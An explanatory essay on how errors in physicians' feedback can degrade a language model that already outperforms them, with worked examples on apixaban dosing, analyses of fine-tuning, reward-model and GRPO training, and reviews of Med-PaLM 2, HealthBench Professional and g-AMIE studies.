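# Training a model on expert feedback when the model already outperforms the experts

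## How an expert's mistake can enter a better model

Companies that build language models pay specialists to improve them. A model first learns from a very large body of text. Physicians, lawyers or programmers then write example answers, label cases, rate the model's output, pick the better of two answers or correct mistakes, and the developer trains the model further on this expert feedback. The method developed when specialists were clearly better than the models. In medicine, that advantage has been in doubt since at least 2023, when Google compared its model Med-PaLM 2 with physicians, but developers still collect the feedback. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". By June, the number of reviewed outputs had passed 700,000. According to OpenAI's *Improving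 health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians rated answers from one model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access.

That is the company's own evaluation, and it measures physicians' approval, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. But it shows why their feedback has become hard to use. Physicians still get some questions right that the model gets wrong, so a developer who ignored them would miss useful corrections. However, some of their corrections will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

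### One wrong mark and three ways to train on it

Suppose a model is asked what dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, the US FDA label recommends for an 82-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. He weighs 74 kg, and his creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.1 mg/dL. The model answers 5 mg twice daily, which is the standard dose. The label recommends the lower dose of 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age of 80 or more, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This man has only the first, so the model is right. A physician reviewing the answer marks it wrong and writes "2.5 mg twice daily", and the mark goes into the training data.

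The patient is invented, but physicians do give the low dose to patients like him. *Apixaban Dose in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation and Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Fudim, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a trial whose investigators were supposed to follow the label. Fewer than half of the 229 patients on the low dose qualified for it.

The mark's effect on the model depends on how the developer trains it. The most direct method is fine-tuning on expert answers, which makes the physician's text a more probable reply to the question. Training lowers the loss $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the physician's answer and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that answer under the model. The formula doesn't take into account whether $y$ is true. Suppose the model gives 95% probability to the 5 mg answer and 5% to the 2.5 mg answer. The loss is about 0.05 if the physician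 confirms 5 mg and about 3 if the physician writes 2.5 mg. So the largest adjustments come from answers that contradict the model where it is most confident, and those include the experts' worst mistakes as well as their most useful corrections.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) treats this kind of fine-tuning as imitation of an expert who makes random mistakes. In its experiments on school mathematics, plain imitation worked well when the teacher's answers contained little noise. When the answers were noisy, it did much worse than the paper's alternative, a variant of training on the student model's own attempts.

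A second method puts another model in between. The physician's mark becomes a preference pair, two answers to one question with a mark for the better one, and here the 2.5 mg answer carries the mark. From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ at

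$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

The developer then has the language model produce answers, scores them with the reward model and trains the language model towards higher scores. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a medical model built this way, with a Bradley–Terry reward model based partly on annotators' preferences. Some developers choose the preferred answers without a rater. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), the preferred answer is always the physician's, and the rejected one comes from a small general model told to reply like a non-expert. If the physician makes a dosing error, the answer containing it is therefore still labelled as the better one.

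Optimisation can also turn a narrow majority among raters into a much stronger preference in the model. Suppose 58 of every 100 raters prefer the low dose for this man. The reward model's fitted scores for the two doses then differ by $\ln(58/42)$, or about 0.32. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the model as it was before training on the feedback. At the optimum of the trade-off between score and penalty, the odds of the low dose are the odds before training times $e^{0.32/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 25, so a model that wrongly gave the low dose 10% of the time would now give it about 74% of the time. A reward model also scores answers that nobody rated, so a leaning towards low doses for old people may carry over to other patients, and perhaps to other drugs.

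The third method is reinforcement learning on agreement with a label. The developer stores "2.5 mg" as the answer, lets the model try the question several times and gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that matches and 0 to the rest. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely. Say seven of eight attempts give 5 mg and one gives 2.5 mg. The wrong answer, 2.5 mg, gets an $A$ of about +2.6, and each right answer gets about −0.4. If all eight attempts give 5 mg, every reward is 0, so every $A$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

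Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, base their account of wrong labels on this property. They call a wrong label "active" if the model sometimes produces that answer itself, and "inactive" if it never does. Inactive labels waste attempts, while active ones pull the model towards the mistake. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, warns that a model that never succeeds at a task can't improve at it by this method. The same limit protects a model from learning mistakes it never makes, but it offers our patient little protection. A model that gives 2.5 mg in 5% of its attempts has a 34% chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts, and about a 98% chance over ten passes through the data. Experts' mistakes tend to be plausible, which makes a model likely to produce them too.

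### Better than the teachers and still worse off

Suppose the starting model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and the physicians answer 80%. After training on the physicians' feedback, the model answers 85% correctly. It still outperforms the physicians by five percentage points, but it has degraded, meaning that it is five points worse than the starting model.

Now suppose that training brings the model to 91%, and that the same model, trained on correct labels for the same questions, would have reached a ceiling of 95%. The model has improved on its starting point and beaten its teachers, but mistakes in the labels have held it four points below that ceiling. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured a ceiling of this kind when they trained strong models on the labels of weaker ones. Measuring it requires correct labels, which developers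 usually lack. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) addressed this problem for medical calculations by recomputing the labels and running the same training twice, once on the old labels and once on the new.

A model can end up more accurate than its teachers because it doesn't copy them perfectly. If it agreed with them on every question, its accuracy would equal theirs. In practice, training is short, most of the labels are right, and the starting model already handles much of the task, so the model learns the general pattern without learning all of the experts' errors. How many errors it learns has to be measured, and its accuracy is not guaranteed to stay above 90%.

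Experiments in mathematics, where the correct answers are known, have produced both outcomes. Yang and colleagues started from a small model that averaged 24.8% on six benchmarks. It reached 44.5% after training with a tenth of the labels replaced by strings it was unlikely to produce. It still improved when half were replaced, but only to 36.1%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematical model on labels that were all wrong. It scored 8–10% below the same model trained on clean labels. When they used random numbers as labels, it scored 6.7–27.8% below the starting model.

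In the wrong-label run, the model still beat its starting point on a single attempt per problem, but it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Given several attempts per problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer than the starting model. The single-attempt gain therefore probably came from better presentation, and a developer who looked only at first attempts would have missed the decline.

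Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human mistakes. They took 600 database questions from a standard training set, found errors in 372 of them and corrected the errors by hand. Across five starting models, training on the original labels gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Random, systematic and shared error

How much harm a wrong label does depends a good deal on whether other labels repeat it. For example, a physician at the end of a long shift might misread a creatinine of 1.1 as 1.7 and mark the low dose as correct. This is a random error, which varies from case to case and which the next physician would probably not make.

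A physician who believes that one characteristic is enough for the lower dose will make the same mistake for every patient over 80. This systematic error is understandable. *Appropriateness of DOAC Prescribing Before and During Hospital Admission*, a Belgian hospital study, points out that other drugs in apixaban's class do need only one factor for a reduction. The pattern is also easy for a model to learn. *Guideline-discordant dosing of direct-acting oral anticoagulants in the veterans health administration* found that, among American patients whose only qualifying characteristic was their age, the odds of a wrongly reduced dose were more than five times as high with a creatinine just under the cut-off as with a creatinine below 1.

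A shared error is a systematic error that several experts make, and their agreement hides it. In *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) followed Korean patients who met exactly one of the three dose-reduction criteria. Among those aged 80 or over, 336 of 578 were on the low dose. If physicians labelled training data the way they prescribe, a majority vote on our patient would be wrong, and a second opinion would more often confirm the mistake than catch it. Prescribing is imperfect evidence, since a physician may know the drug label and depart from it on purpose. Fudim and colleagues suspect that fear of bleeding is a common motive, which would explain why the errors tend toward the low dose.

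The distinction helps with a disagreement about how dangerous wrong labels are. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, finds that the outcome depends on $J$, the chance that a right answer earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. When $J$ is above zero, errors mostly slow the learning down. When it is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate the model's output. An expert who is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions has a $J$ of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. That would be safe if the expert judged every attempt afresh and made errors independently each time, but a stored label repeats the same error on every pass. On the apixaban question, the right dose always earns 0 and the wrong dose always earns 1, so $J$ for that question is −1. Zhu and Kang make much the same objection to earlier work that had found training robust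 to randomly flipped rewards.

The rest of the data can keep the model from learning an expert's mistake. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, accuracy rose on wrongly labelled problems almost as fast as on correctly labelled ones, and they attribute this to what the model learned from the correct ones. Correct examples could plausibly make up for a random slip, such as one wrong dose of apixaban, because the next five answers about the drug have the right dose. But if the error is systematic, those five answers repeat it, so the model has no correct examples there to learn from.

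### Where the expert's view is the standard

The physician was wrong about what the label recommends, which is a matter of fact, but may have a reasonable argument about what this patient should take. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in strokes or major bleeding between the two doses after a year. Their study had too few events to settle the matter, with 15 strokes or other clots and 15 major bleeds among 1,944 patients, and the Belgian study cites earlier work in which underdosing was associated with a nearly fivefold risk of stroke. A careful physician could still prefer the low dose for a frail man who has bled before. If the patient fears a bleed more than a stroke, that is also a valid reason to choose the low dose, even if the dosing table recommends otherwise.

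The same feedback can mean different things. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives the example of two clinicians who reject a computer's suggestion of a diabetes drug. One is a novice who doesn't know the drug well, and the other is an experienced internist who has seen that the patient's potassium is high, at 5.6. Ordinary preference training would treat the two rejections alike, though only the internist's contains information about the patient.

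Questions of value may have no correct answer to score anyone against. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether the choices in 50 clinical cases promoted, violated or were neutral toward particular values. On average, two physicians agreed 59% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a value was at stake at all, and only 17% were between "promotes" and "violates". It would be odd to count these disagreements as errors. Similarly, OpenAI's product for hospitals can draw on an institution's own approved policies, and the people who wrote those policies are right by definition about what that hospital does. A model that has learned the national guideline perfectly would still need their correction.

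### What telling knowledge from error could gain

For questions that do have a right answer, simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Take yes-or-no questions on which the model is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%, and let their errors be independent. Out of 100 questions:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Model wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The model and the expert disagree on 26 of the 100 questions, and the expert is right on 8 of those, or 31%. A model that copies the expert exactly scores 80%. If the developer ignores the expert, the model stays at 90%. Choosing the correct answer every time they disagree would raise the score to 98%, because both are wrong on only two questions. Separating the expert's knowledge from the expert's errors could therefore add up to 8 points to the model's score.

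Disagreement alone doesn't identify the cases where the expert is right, because the model is right in 69% of disagreements. The developer needs to find a type of question on which the expert is right in more than half of them. Suppose 6of the 26 disagreements depend on information that is available to the physician but not to the model, and the physician is right in 5 of those 6. Using the physician's answer in those 6 cases and the model's everywhere else raises accuracy from 90% to 90 + 5 − 1 = 94%, which is half of the available gain.

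It is generous to assume that the model's and the expert's errors are independent, because models learn from text that physicians wrote and may well have absorbed some of the same mistakes. If both are wrong on 5 questions in 100 instead of 2, with their separate accuracies unchanged, they disagree on only 20 questions. The expert is right on 5 of these, so perfect selection between their answers reaches 95% accuracy. If the expert is wrong wherever the model is, selection can't improve on the model's accuracy, and every correction that changes one of the model's answers makes it worse.

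## Finding out where the model is better: Med-PaLM 2 and later medical models

To work out how often the expert is right when expert and model disagree, a developer has to know the right answers. Exam questions come with an answer key, but people mostly ask medical models questions such as whether a rash after a course of antibiotics is dangerous, which have many acceptable answers and no key. Developers usually show the answers to physicians and ask which is better. This works well while the physicians know more than the model. The results are harder to interpret once the physicians may know less, because they belong to the group that the model is supposed to have outperformed.

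### Google's comparison of 2023

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's general language model PaLM 2 trained further on medical questions. Med-PaLM 2 correctly answered 85.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A variant whose further training used only MedQA reached 86.5%, a record at the time.

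On PubMedQA, a set of 500 questions about the abstracts of research papers, Med-PaLM 2's best score was 81.8% and the human score was 78.0%. Singhal and colleagues thought that mistakes in the answer key accounted for most of the questions strong models still got wrong. If they were right, the test could no longer show how far ahead of people the models were.

For open questions, physicians first rated answers one at a time, without knowing who had written them. On 140 consumer health questions, they rated the model about level with other physicians. The sample was too small to detect modest differences, so the team moved to 1,066 questions and a more sensitive method. Raters saw a model answer and a physician answer to the same question side by side, and picked the better one or declared a tie. They did this on nine axes: agreement with medical consensus, comprehension of the question, recall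 of facts, reasoning, unwanted content, omissions, demographic bias, and the severity and likelihood of possible harm.

Med-PaLM 2 did better than the physicians on eight of the nine axes. For example, raters thought its answer better reflected medical consensus in 72.9% of the comparisons. The physicians did better on the remaining axis, which covered inaccurate or irrelevant content. Because that axis combines the two, the result doesn't show whether the model made more factual errors than the physicians or just included more irrelevant material, and a developer would need to know which when deciding whose facts to trust.

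The comparison had some sensible safeguards. The physicians who wrote the answers had no time limit and could consult reference works. The raters came from a pool of 15 physicians, six in the United States, five in India and four in the United Kingdom, whose fields ranged from general practice to cardiology and surgery. They saw the two answers in random order and without labels. Three of them had written some of the physicians' answers for an earlier study, but none rated their own, and the rating took place eight to ten weeks after the writing.

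Even with the labels hidden, an attentive rater could probably have learned to tell the model's answers from the physicians' after a few dozen pairs, because the model's were usually longer. In the 140-question set, the median Med-PaLM 2 answer was 794 characters long, and the median physician answer was 337.5. Length also affects the scores directly, since a longer answer has more room for relevant facts and is less likely to omit something important, but also has more room for material that doesn't belong. Med-PaLM 2 won on eight measures and lost on unwanted content, which is roughly what one would expect if length mattered a good deal. Singhal and colleagues say that length may have contributed, but it can hardly be the whole explanation, since an extra paragraph doesn't obviously make an answer less likely to cause harm.

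The agreement figures need similar care. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Three physicians rated each answer in the 140-question set, and kappa was above 0.8 for ten of the twelve rating questions and above 0.6 for the other two, which concerned missing content and unnecessary content. Those are high values, but they come from the small study, in which the model and the physicians were about level. The team didn't measure agreement on the side-by-side preferences, which produced the famous result.

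The comparison with physicians has other limits. Each physician wrote one answer per question, for an imagined reader of average ability and with no clinical scenario, so the study can't show how much physicians' answers vary or how physicians would have answered an actual patient. The raters had no examples of better and worse answers, and nobody had formally validated the rating scheme.

### What physicians contributed to its training

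With so many physicians' preferences in the paper, it would be easy to suppose that Google trained Med-PaLM 2 on them. The paper reports no such training. The physicians' ratings served to evaluate a model whose training was already complete. The training data came from elsewhere, in the following proportions:

| Dataset | Type of question | Examples | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
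| MedQA | Multiple choice | 10,178 | 37.5% |
| MedMCQA | Multiple choice | 182,822 | 37.5% |
| HealthSearchQA | Long answer | 45 | 17.6% |
| LiveQA | Long answer | 10 | 3.9% |
| MedicationQA | Long answer | 9 | 3.5% |

So 64 long answers made up a quarter of what the model saw in this stage of training. On average, each one appeared about a thousand times as often as a multiple-choice question. Singhal and colleagues write that they aligned the model using public question-answering data and "physician-written responses". Physicians therefore probably wrote at least some of the 64 answers, although the breakdown of the mixture doesn't list who wrote them.

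This does count as expert feedback, in a concentrated form. If one of the 64 answers had contained a medical error, that error would have appeared in about one of every 256 training samples. But the study didn't test how these answers affected the model's accuracy. It also doesn't show what would have happened if Google had then trained the model on the 1,066 sets of preferences, including those in which the raters favoured the worse answer.

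### When the judge knows less than the model

Suppose a physician marks yes-or-no answers as correct whenever they match the physician's own view. Let $a$ be the error rate of whoever wrote the answers, $b$ the physician's error rate, and $c$ the share of questions that both get wrong. The physician marks an answer as correct when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate

$$(1 - a - b + c) + c = 1 - a - b + 2c.$$

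With a physician who is right 80% of the time, this gives some odd results:

| Who wrote the answers | Actually correct | Marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect model | 100% | 80% |
| A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 90% | 74% |
| A second physician, with independent errors | 80% | 68% |
| A second physician, who shares half of the first one's errors | 80% | 80% |
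| The same physician | 80% | 100% |

If the two physicians err independently, the model still ranks ahead of the second physician, by 74% to 68%. But if they share half of their errors, the second physician moves ahead of the model despite being less accurate. The order reverses once both physicians are wrong on more than 7 questions in 100, compared with 4 in 100 if their errors were independent. Adding more raters who hold the same mistaken belief won't restore the correct order.

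On this account, physicians who judge a better model should underrate it. That makes Med-PaLM 2's win more impressive, since its judges presumably shared some mistakes with its competitors. But raters also respond to things other than correctness. On Stanford HAI's *MedArena*, clinicians put their own questions to competing models and explain why they prefer one answer to another. The most common reason, at 32%, was depth and detail, and users significantly preferred longer answers. Detail is often a good reason to prefer an answer, but a confident and detailed answer can still give the wrong dose. The two biases work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the preferences alone which was larger.

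My toy rater seems too simple, because real raters don't just compare answers with a fixed opinion. It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. A physician who has forgotten that creatinine affects the apixaban dose may remember on reading it, and an answer that cites the drug label can send the reader to check. This is the best reason to think that experts can usefully judge a model somewhat better than themselves. But it helps least with the systematic errors that do the most damage in training, because a physician who is sure that being over 80 is enough for the low dose has no reason to look anything up.

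### HealthBench Professional

Some of these problems are smaller if physicians decide what a good answer must contain before anyone grades it. For HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, physicians wrote a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each of 525 conversations in which a clinician asks for help with a consultation, documentation or research. The scoring also adjusts for length, which removes some of the advantage that Med-PaLM 2 may have had.

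According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT with a clinical search function, and 48.1 without that setup. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7.

The smaller gap matters more to a developer considering further training on expert feedback, because that training changes the model, and the model on its own led the physicians by 4.4 points. The remaining 10.9 points came with the clinical workspace, and The Decoder points out that it is unclear how much of this reflects a better setup and how much reflects how OpenAI built the test. The lead also depended on the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was level with the physicians at 43.8, and xAI's Grok 4.20 was well behind them at 36.1.

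OpenAI built the test and reported that its own system won, which calls for some caution, but it has published the data so others can repeat the evaluation. The selection of cases probably worked against the models. About a third came from sessions in which doctors deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, while no cases were chosen for being hard for physicians.

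The rubrics may favour the model instead. OpenAI describes turning physicians' reviews of its models' answers into rubrics and evaluation criteria, and it has also used physicians' feedback in training. A model trained on that feedback has been trained extensively to do what such rubrics reward, such as saying when a patient should seek urgent care. A physician writing an answer may know just as much medicine and still leave that out.

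The best system in April still lost about 41 points out of 100 on criteria written by physicians. Some of those points must reflect things that physicians knew and the model missed, which is the knowledge a developer would like to collect. But other physicians, with all the time they wanted, lost even more, perhaps because they wrote too briefly or disagreed with the criteria. A mistaken criterion takes points away from a correct answer, so having physicians write the rubric instead of rating answers makes their judgements more consistent, but their errors can still affect the scores.

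OpenAI's other published results show how much depends on what doctors are asked. Before launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. Ordinary questions are much easier than those in the benchmark, which explains much of the contrast with the score of 59.0. But doctors who rate answers this way can object only to the mistakes they notice. In a smaller comparison of 355 examples, three doctors independently named the correct sources, and the system cited those sources more often than physicians did. This result is easier to check, because anyone who doubts the doctors' choice of a source can read it.

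Newer models have since raised the scores. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open evaluation project run by researchers outside OpenAI, tested 22 models on the same 525 conversations and broke down the results of ten by specialty and type of task. Among the six kinds of medical expertise it covered, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worst on medical calculation, at 56.3, and best on communication with patients, at 82.0. Even its lowest score was above the 43.7 that OpenAI reported for physicians on the whole test. This suggests that the model is better in all six areas, but physicians who average 43.7 overall could still score 65 in some categories.

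Small technical choices can also change these numbers. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on September 3 and revised the model's HealthBench figures on September 22 because it had configured the evaluation incorrectly.

### Where specialists led

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence on the other side. It combined 83 studies, published up to June 2024, in which language models tried to diagnose patients from written cases or images. On average, the models were right 52.1% of the time. Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 27.1). Non-expert physicians were only 0.6 points more accurate (−14.5 to 15.7), so the data were compatible with a sizeable lead for either the physicians or the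 models.

These figures are weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. Only 17 of the 83 studies compared a model with physicians, and Takita and colleagues judged 76% of the 83 to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or because nobody knew whether the models had seen the cases in training. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that most of the studies didn't report in a standard way how they prompted the models. The average also includes many results from GPT-3.5, which was already old by 2024. GPT-4 performed significantly worse than the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did not differ significantly from them, but only one study had compared each model with physicians, so that finding means very little.

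All of these models are more than two years old, so 15.8 points is not a reliable estimate of the lead specialists have today. The gap between the two groups of physicians is more likely to have lasted. In these studies, a model could be about level with one group and far behind the other. If a developer compares a model with general practitioners but then pays cardiologists for feedback, the comparison doesn't show whether the model is better than the cardiologists, and the developer may ignore useful corrections.

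Specialists may also keep an advantage that tests on written cases can't measure. Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi (2025), in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, point out that someone has already taken the history and examined the patient before the model receives a written case. They also worry that models give too much weight to rare diseases that fit the symptoms closely, where an experienced physician would start with common ones. Their paper is an opinion piece, and a randomised study of the conversational system AMIE provides some evidence against the first point. It compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in simulated text consultations and reported good results for AMIE. But a text consultation leaves out the physical examination, and a physician's feedback is most likely to contain something new to the model when it draws on what the physician saw or felt.

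More recent models, too, are stronger in some areas than others. In *InclusionMed*, all ten leading models scored lower on planning and carrying out treatment (median 53.0) than on assessment and diagnosis (median 59.1). Eight of the ten showed the same pattern on PhysicianBench, a separate test in which models work inside a simulated patient-record system. These strengths also differ a lot between models. In psychiatry, GPT-6 Astra scored 70.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max scored 23.0. A list of subjects on which AI beats physicians would therefore be of little use to someone training a particular model.

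The areas where a model scores lowest aren't necessarily the best places to collect physicians' feedback, because the questions there may be hard for physicians too. If a model gets 50% of treatment questions right and physicians get 40%, their feedback could do more harm there than on diagnosis, where the model might get 80% and the physicians 85%.

### Comparing by question type

To find out where its model is better, a developer has to compare it with the experts separately on each type of question. Anybody should be able to recognise the types without knowing the answer, as with drug doses, calculations from lab results or diagnoses from a written history, because the developer will later have to sort new feedback by type before knowing whether it is correct. This rules out a type like "questions that physicians tend to get wrong". It is also best to fix the types before looking at any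 results, because with enough types the experts will lead in a few by luck.

Each type then needs a reference standard that comes from neither the raters nor the model. If a physician on the rating panel also wrote the reference answers, the same mistaken belief would count in the physicians' favour both in the ratings and in the comparison with the reference. For a question about what a drug label recommends, the standard is the label. For a calculation, it is the reworked arithmetic, and for a diagnosis, it may be a later test result. *InclusionMed* includes a test of roughly this kind, using 312 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital with the final diagnosis removed. Some questions, like how gently to deliver bad news, have no such standard. A developer can still ask which answer physicians prefer, as long as the developer doesn't report that preference as accuracy.

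The model may also have read published cases during training. Takahashi and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones. Google's team checked for this in 2023 by searching the training text for long passages from the test questions. The share of questions with a match ranged from 0.9% in MedQA to 48% in a set on medical genetics. The matches made a significant difference in only one of nine datasets, where the model scored 4.6 points higher on questions it might have seen. This is reassuring, but the search couldn't find paraphrases, so testing on new cases is safer.

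Next, the starting model and the experts answer the same questions independently. The experts should be the people who will later give the feedback, or at least people with the same training, and they should have the same reference works and time as they will have then. If they will edit the model's drafts, it makes sense to test them on that too, since people may do better or worse with a draft than without one.

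For each type, the developer then counts four outcomes: both right, both wrong, only the model right and only the expert right. The most important number is how often the expert is right when the two disagree, and estimating it takes many questions. The model and expert from before disagree on about a quarter of yes-or-no questions, so 200 questions of one type would produce about 52 disagreements, with the expert right in perhaps 16. The 95% confidence interval for the expert's share would run from about 20% to 44%, so the developer could be fairly sure that the model is more reliable than the expert on this type of question. With only 50 questions, there would be about 13 disagreements. If the expert were right in 4 of them, the interval would run from about 13% to 58%, and the developer still wouldn't know whose answer to prefer.

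## Testing whether the experts' corrections help

Before training on experts' corrections, a developer can test whether they improve the model's answers. Experts who give feedback often start from the model's answer and change it, so this test differs from comparing the model's answers with the experts' own, which shows who does better working alone. Experts correct a sample of the model's answers, just as they would for the training set. Other judges, who have a reference standard and don't know which version is which, then compare each answer before and after the correction. For each type of question, the developer counts how many corrections improved the answer, how many made it worse and how many made no difference.

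The counts depend heavily on how good the model already is. Let $a$ be the share of answers that the model gets right, $f$ the chance that the expert fixes a wrong answer and $h$ the chance that the expert spoils a right one. Accuracy after correction is

$$a + (1-a)f - ah,$$

so the corrections help only if $f/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. With a model that is right half the time, the expert just has to fix wrong answers more often than spoil right ones. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the expert has to do so more than nine times as often.

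Suppose a physician fixes half of the wrong answers and spoils one right answer in ten. If the weaker model gets 50 answers in 100 right, the physician would fix 25 and spoil 5. With a stronger model that gets 90 right, the same physician would fix only 5 and spoil 9, leaving more wrong answers than before.

### Sixty simulated consultations

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025), a Google study, includes a test of this kind, although its purpose was to find out whether physicians could supervise an AI that interviews patients. The system, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, asks a patient questions by text but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or advice. It writes a medical note with a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reviews all of this, edits it and decides whether to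 send the message.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, each with an answer key. They went through every scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human groups were not allowed to give advice. The 20 physicians who reviewed the notes had a median of 12 years' experience and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them. Another 19 primary care physicians then rated both the original and the edited notes.

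The edits failed to improve the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's notes in 93.3% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. They helped the human groups more often:

| Who wrote the draft | Leading diagnosis correct | Edits did not improve diagnostic quality | Implied number improved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 93.3% | 4 |
| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 80% | 12 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 83.3% | 10 |

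Much of this contrast may arise because g-AMIE made fewer mistakes to fix. Its leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 scenarios, compared with 28 for the early-career physicians and 22 for the third group. The number of cases the reviewers improved was a fairly similar share of each total, at 36%, 43% and 45% respectively. This comparison is loose, because the quality ratings covered the whole list of diagnoses and the accuracy figures came from an automated check. Still, it suggests that the reviewers were nearly as good at fixing g-AMIE's mistakes as anyone else's. But they also received 49 g-AMIE notes with a correct leading diagnosis, which they could more easily make worse than better.

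### The edits as training data

The percentages work out to 4 of the 60 scenarios where the edits improved the diagnosis, 43 where they left its quality unchanged and 13 where they made it worse. The 21.7% made worse must be a share of all 60, because no whole number of the 56 unimproved scenarios comes to 21.7%.

Vedadi and colleagues didn't train anything on these edits. If a developer turned each edit into a preference pair, with the edited version marked as better, 13 of the 17 pairs that differ in diagnostic quality would favor the worse diagnosis. A reward model trained on them would tend to give the worse diagnosis a higher score. Labeling the edits this way would be a natural shortcut, because an experienced physician had read each draft and chosen to change it.

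The 43 scenarios with no change in diagnostic quality could also affect the model. In some, the physician may have left the diagnosis alone, so there is no pair to train on. In the rest, the model would learn from whatever the physician changed. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses, so the model might learn to leave its reasons out.

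Keeping only the edits that the reviewers thought important wouldn't help much. They believed that half of g-AMIE's plans needed a clinically significant edit, but the independent judges thought that the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

A developer could use the judges' verdicts to label the pairs instead, but 60 scenarios produce only 17 pairs that differ in diagnostic quality. The edited version was better in 24% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 47%. At that rate, the developer would need about 180 scenarios to get 50 such pairs. In *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), nurse practitioners took 30 hours to make 90 comparisons between pairs of hospital summaries, or 20 minutes each. At that speed, three judges per scenario would need about 180 hours. That is a lot of clinicians' time, but probably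 much less than it would take to collect a full training set and find out afterwards that it made the model worse.

### What the ratings may have missed

The physicians did make useful edits. g-AMIE's notes sometimes included details the patient had never mentioned, about as often as the human groups misremembered something, and the physicians consistently corrected these errors. They also added safety advice. In one scenario, a woman had vomited what looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE recommended an urgent endoscopy, and the reviewing physician added that she should go straight to hospital if the vomiting came back before then. This advice is useful, but a rating of the diagnosis wouldn't capture it.

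The effect also varied within the treatment plan, which an average over the whole plan would hide. Edits tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up recommendations better. If that pattern held up in a larger sample, a developer could train on the follow-up edits and leave out the ones about tests.

Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the reviewers who edited the text and the judges had different purposes. In interviews, reviewers described writing for several readers at once, including the patient, other clinicians and billing staff. A judge thinking only about the patient's care may see no point in a change made for billing staff. The reviewers had no training in the task and could only send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation, so the study probably doesn't show them at their best.

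Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. Ratings vary somewhat by chance, and a note that already has the top rating can only stay there or drop. If g-AMIE's drafts started near the top of the scale, a second round of ratings could be lower even if the edits had done nothing. A developer can check for this by giving the judges some pairs of identical versions. If the judges often rate these differently, small differences between edited and unedited answers are weak evidence that the edits had an effect.

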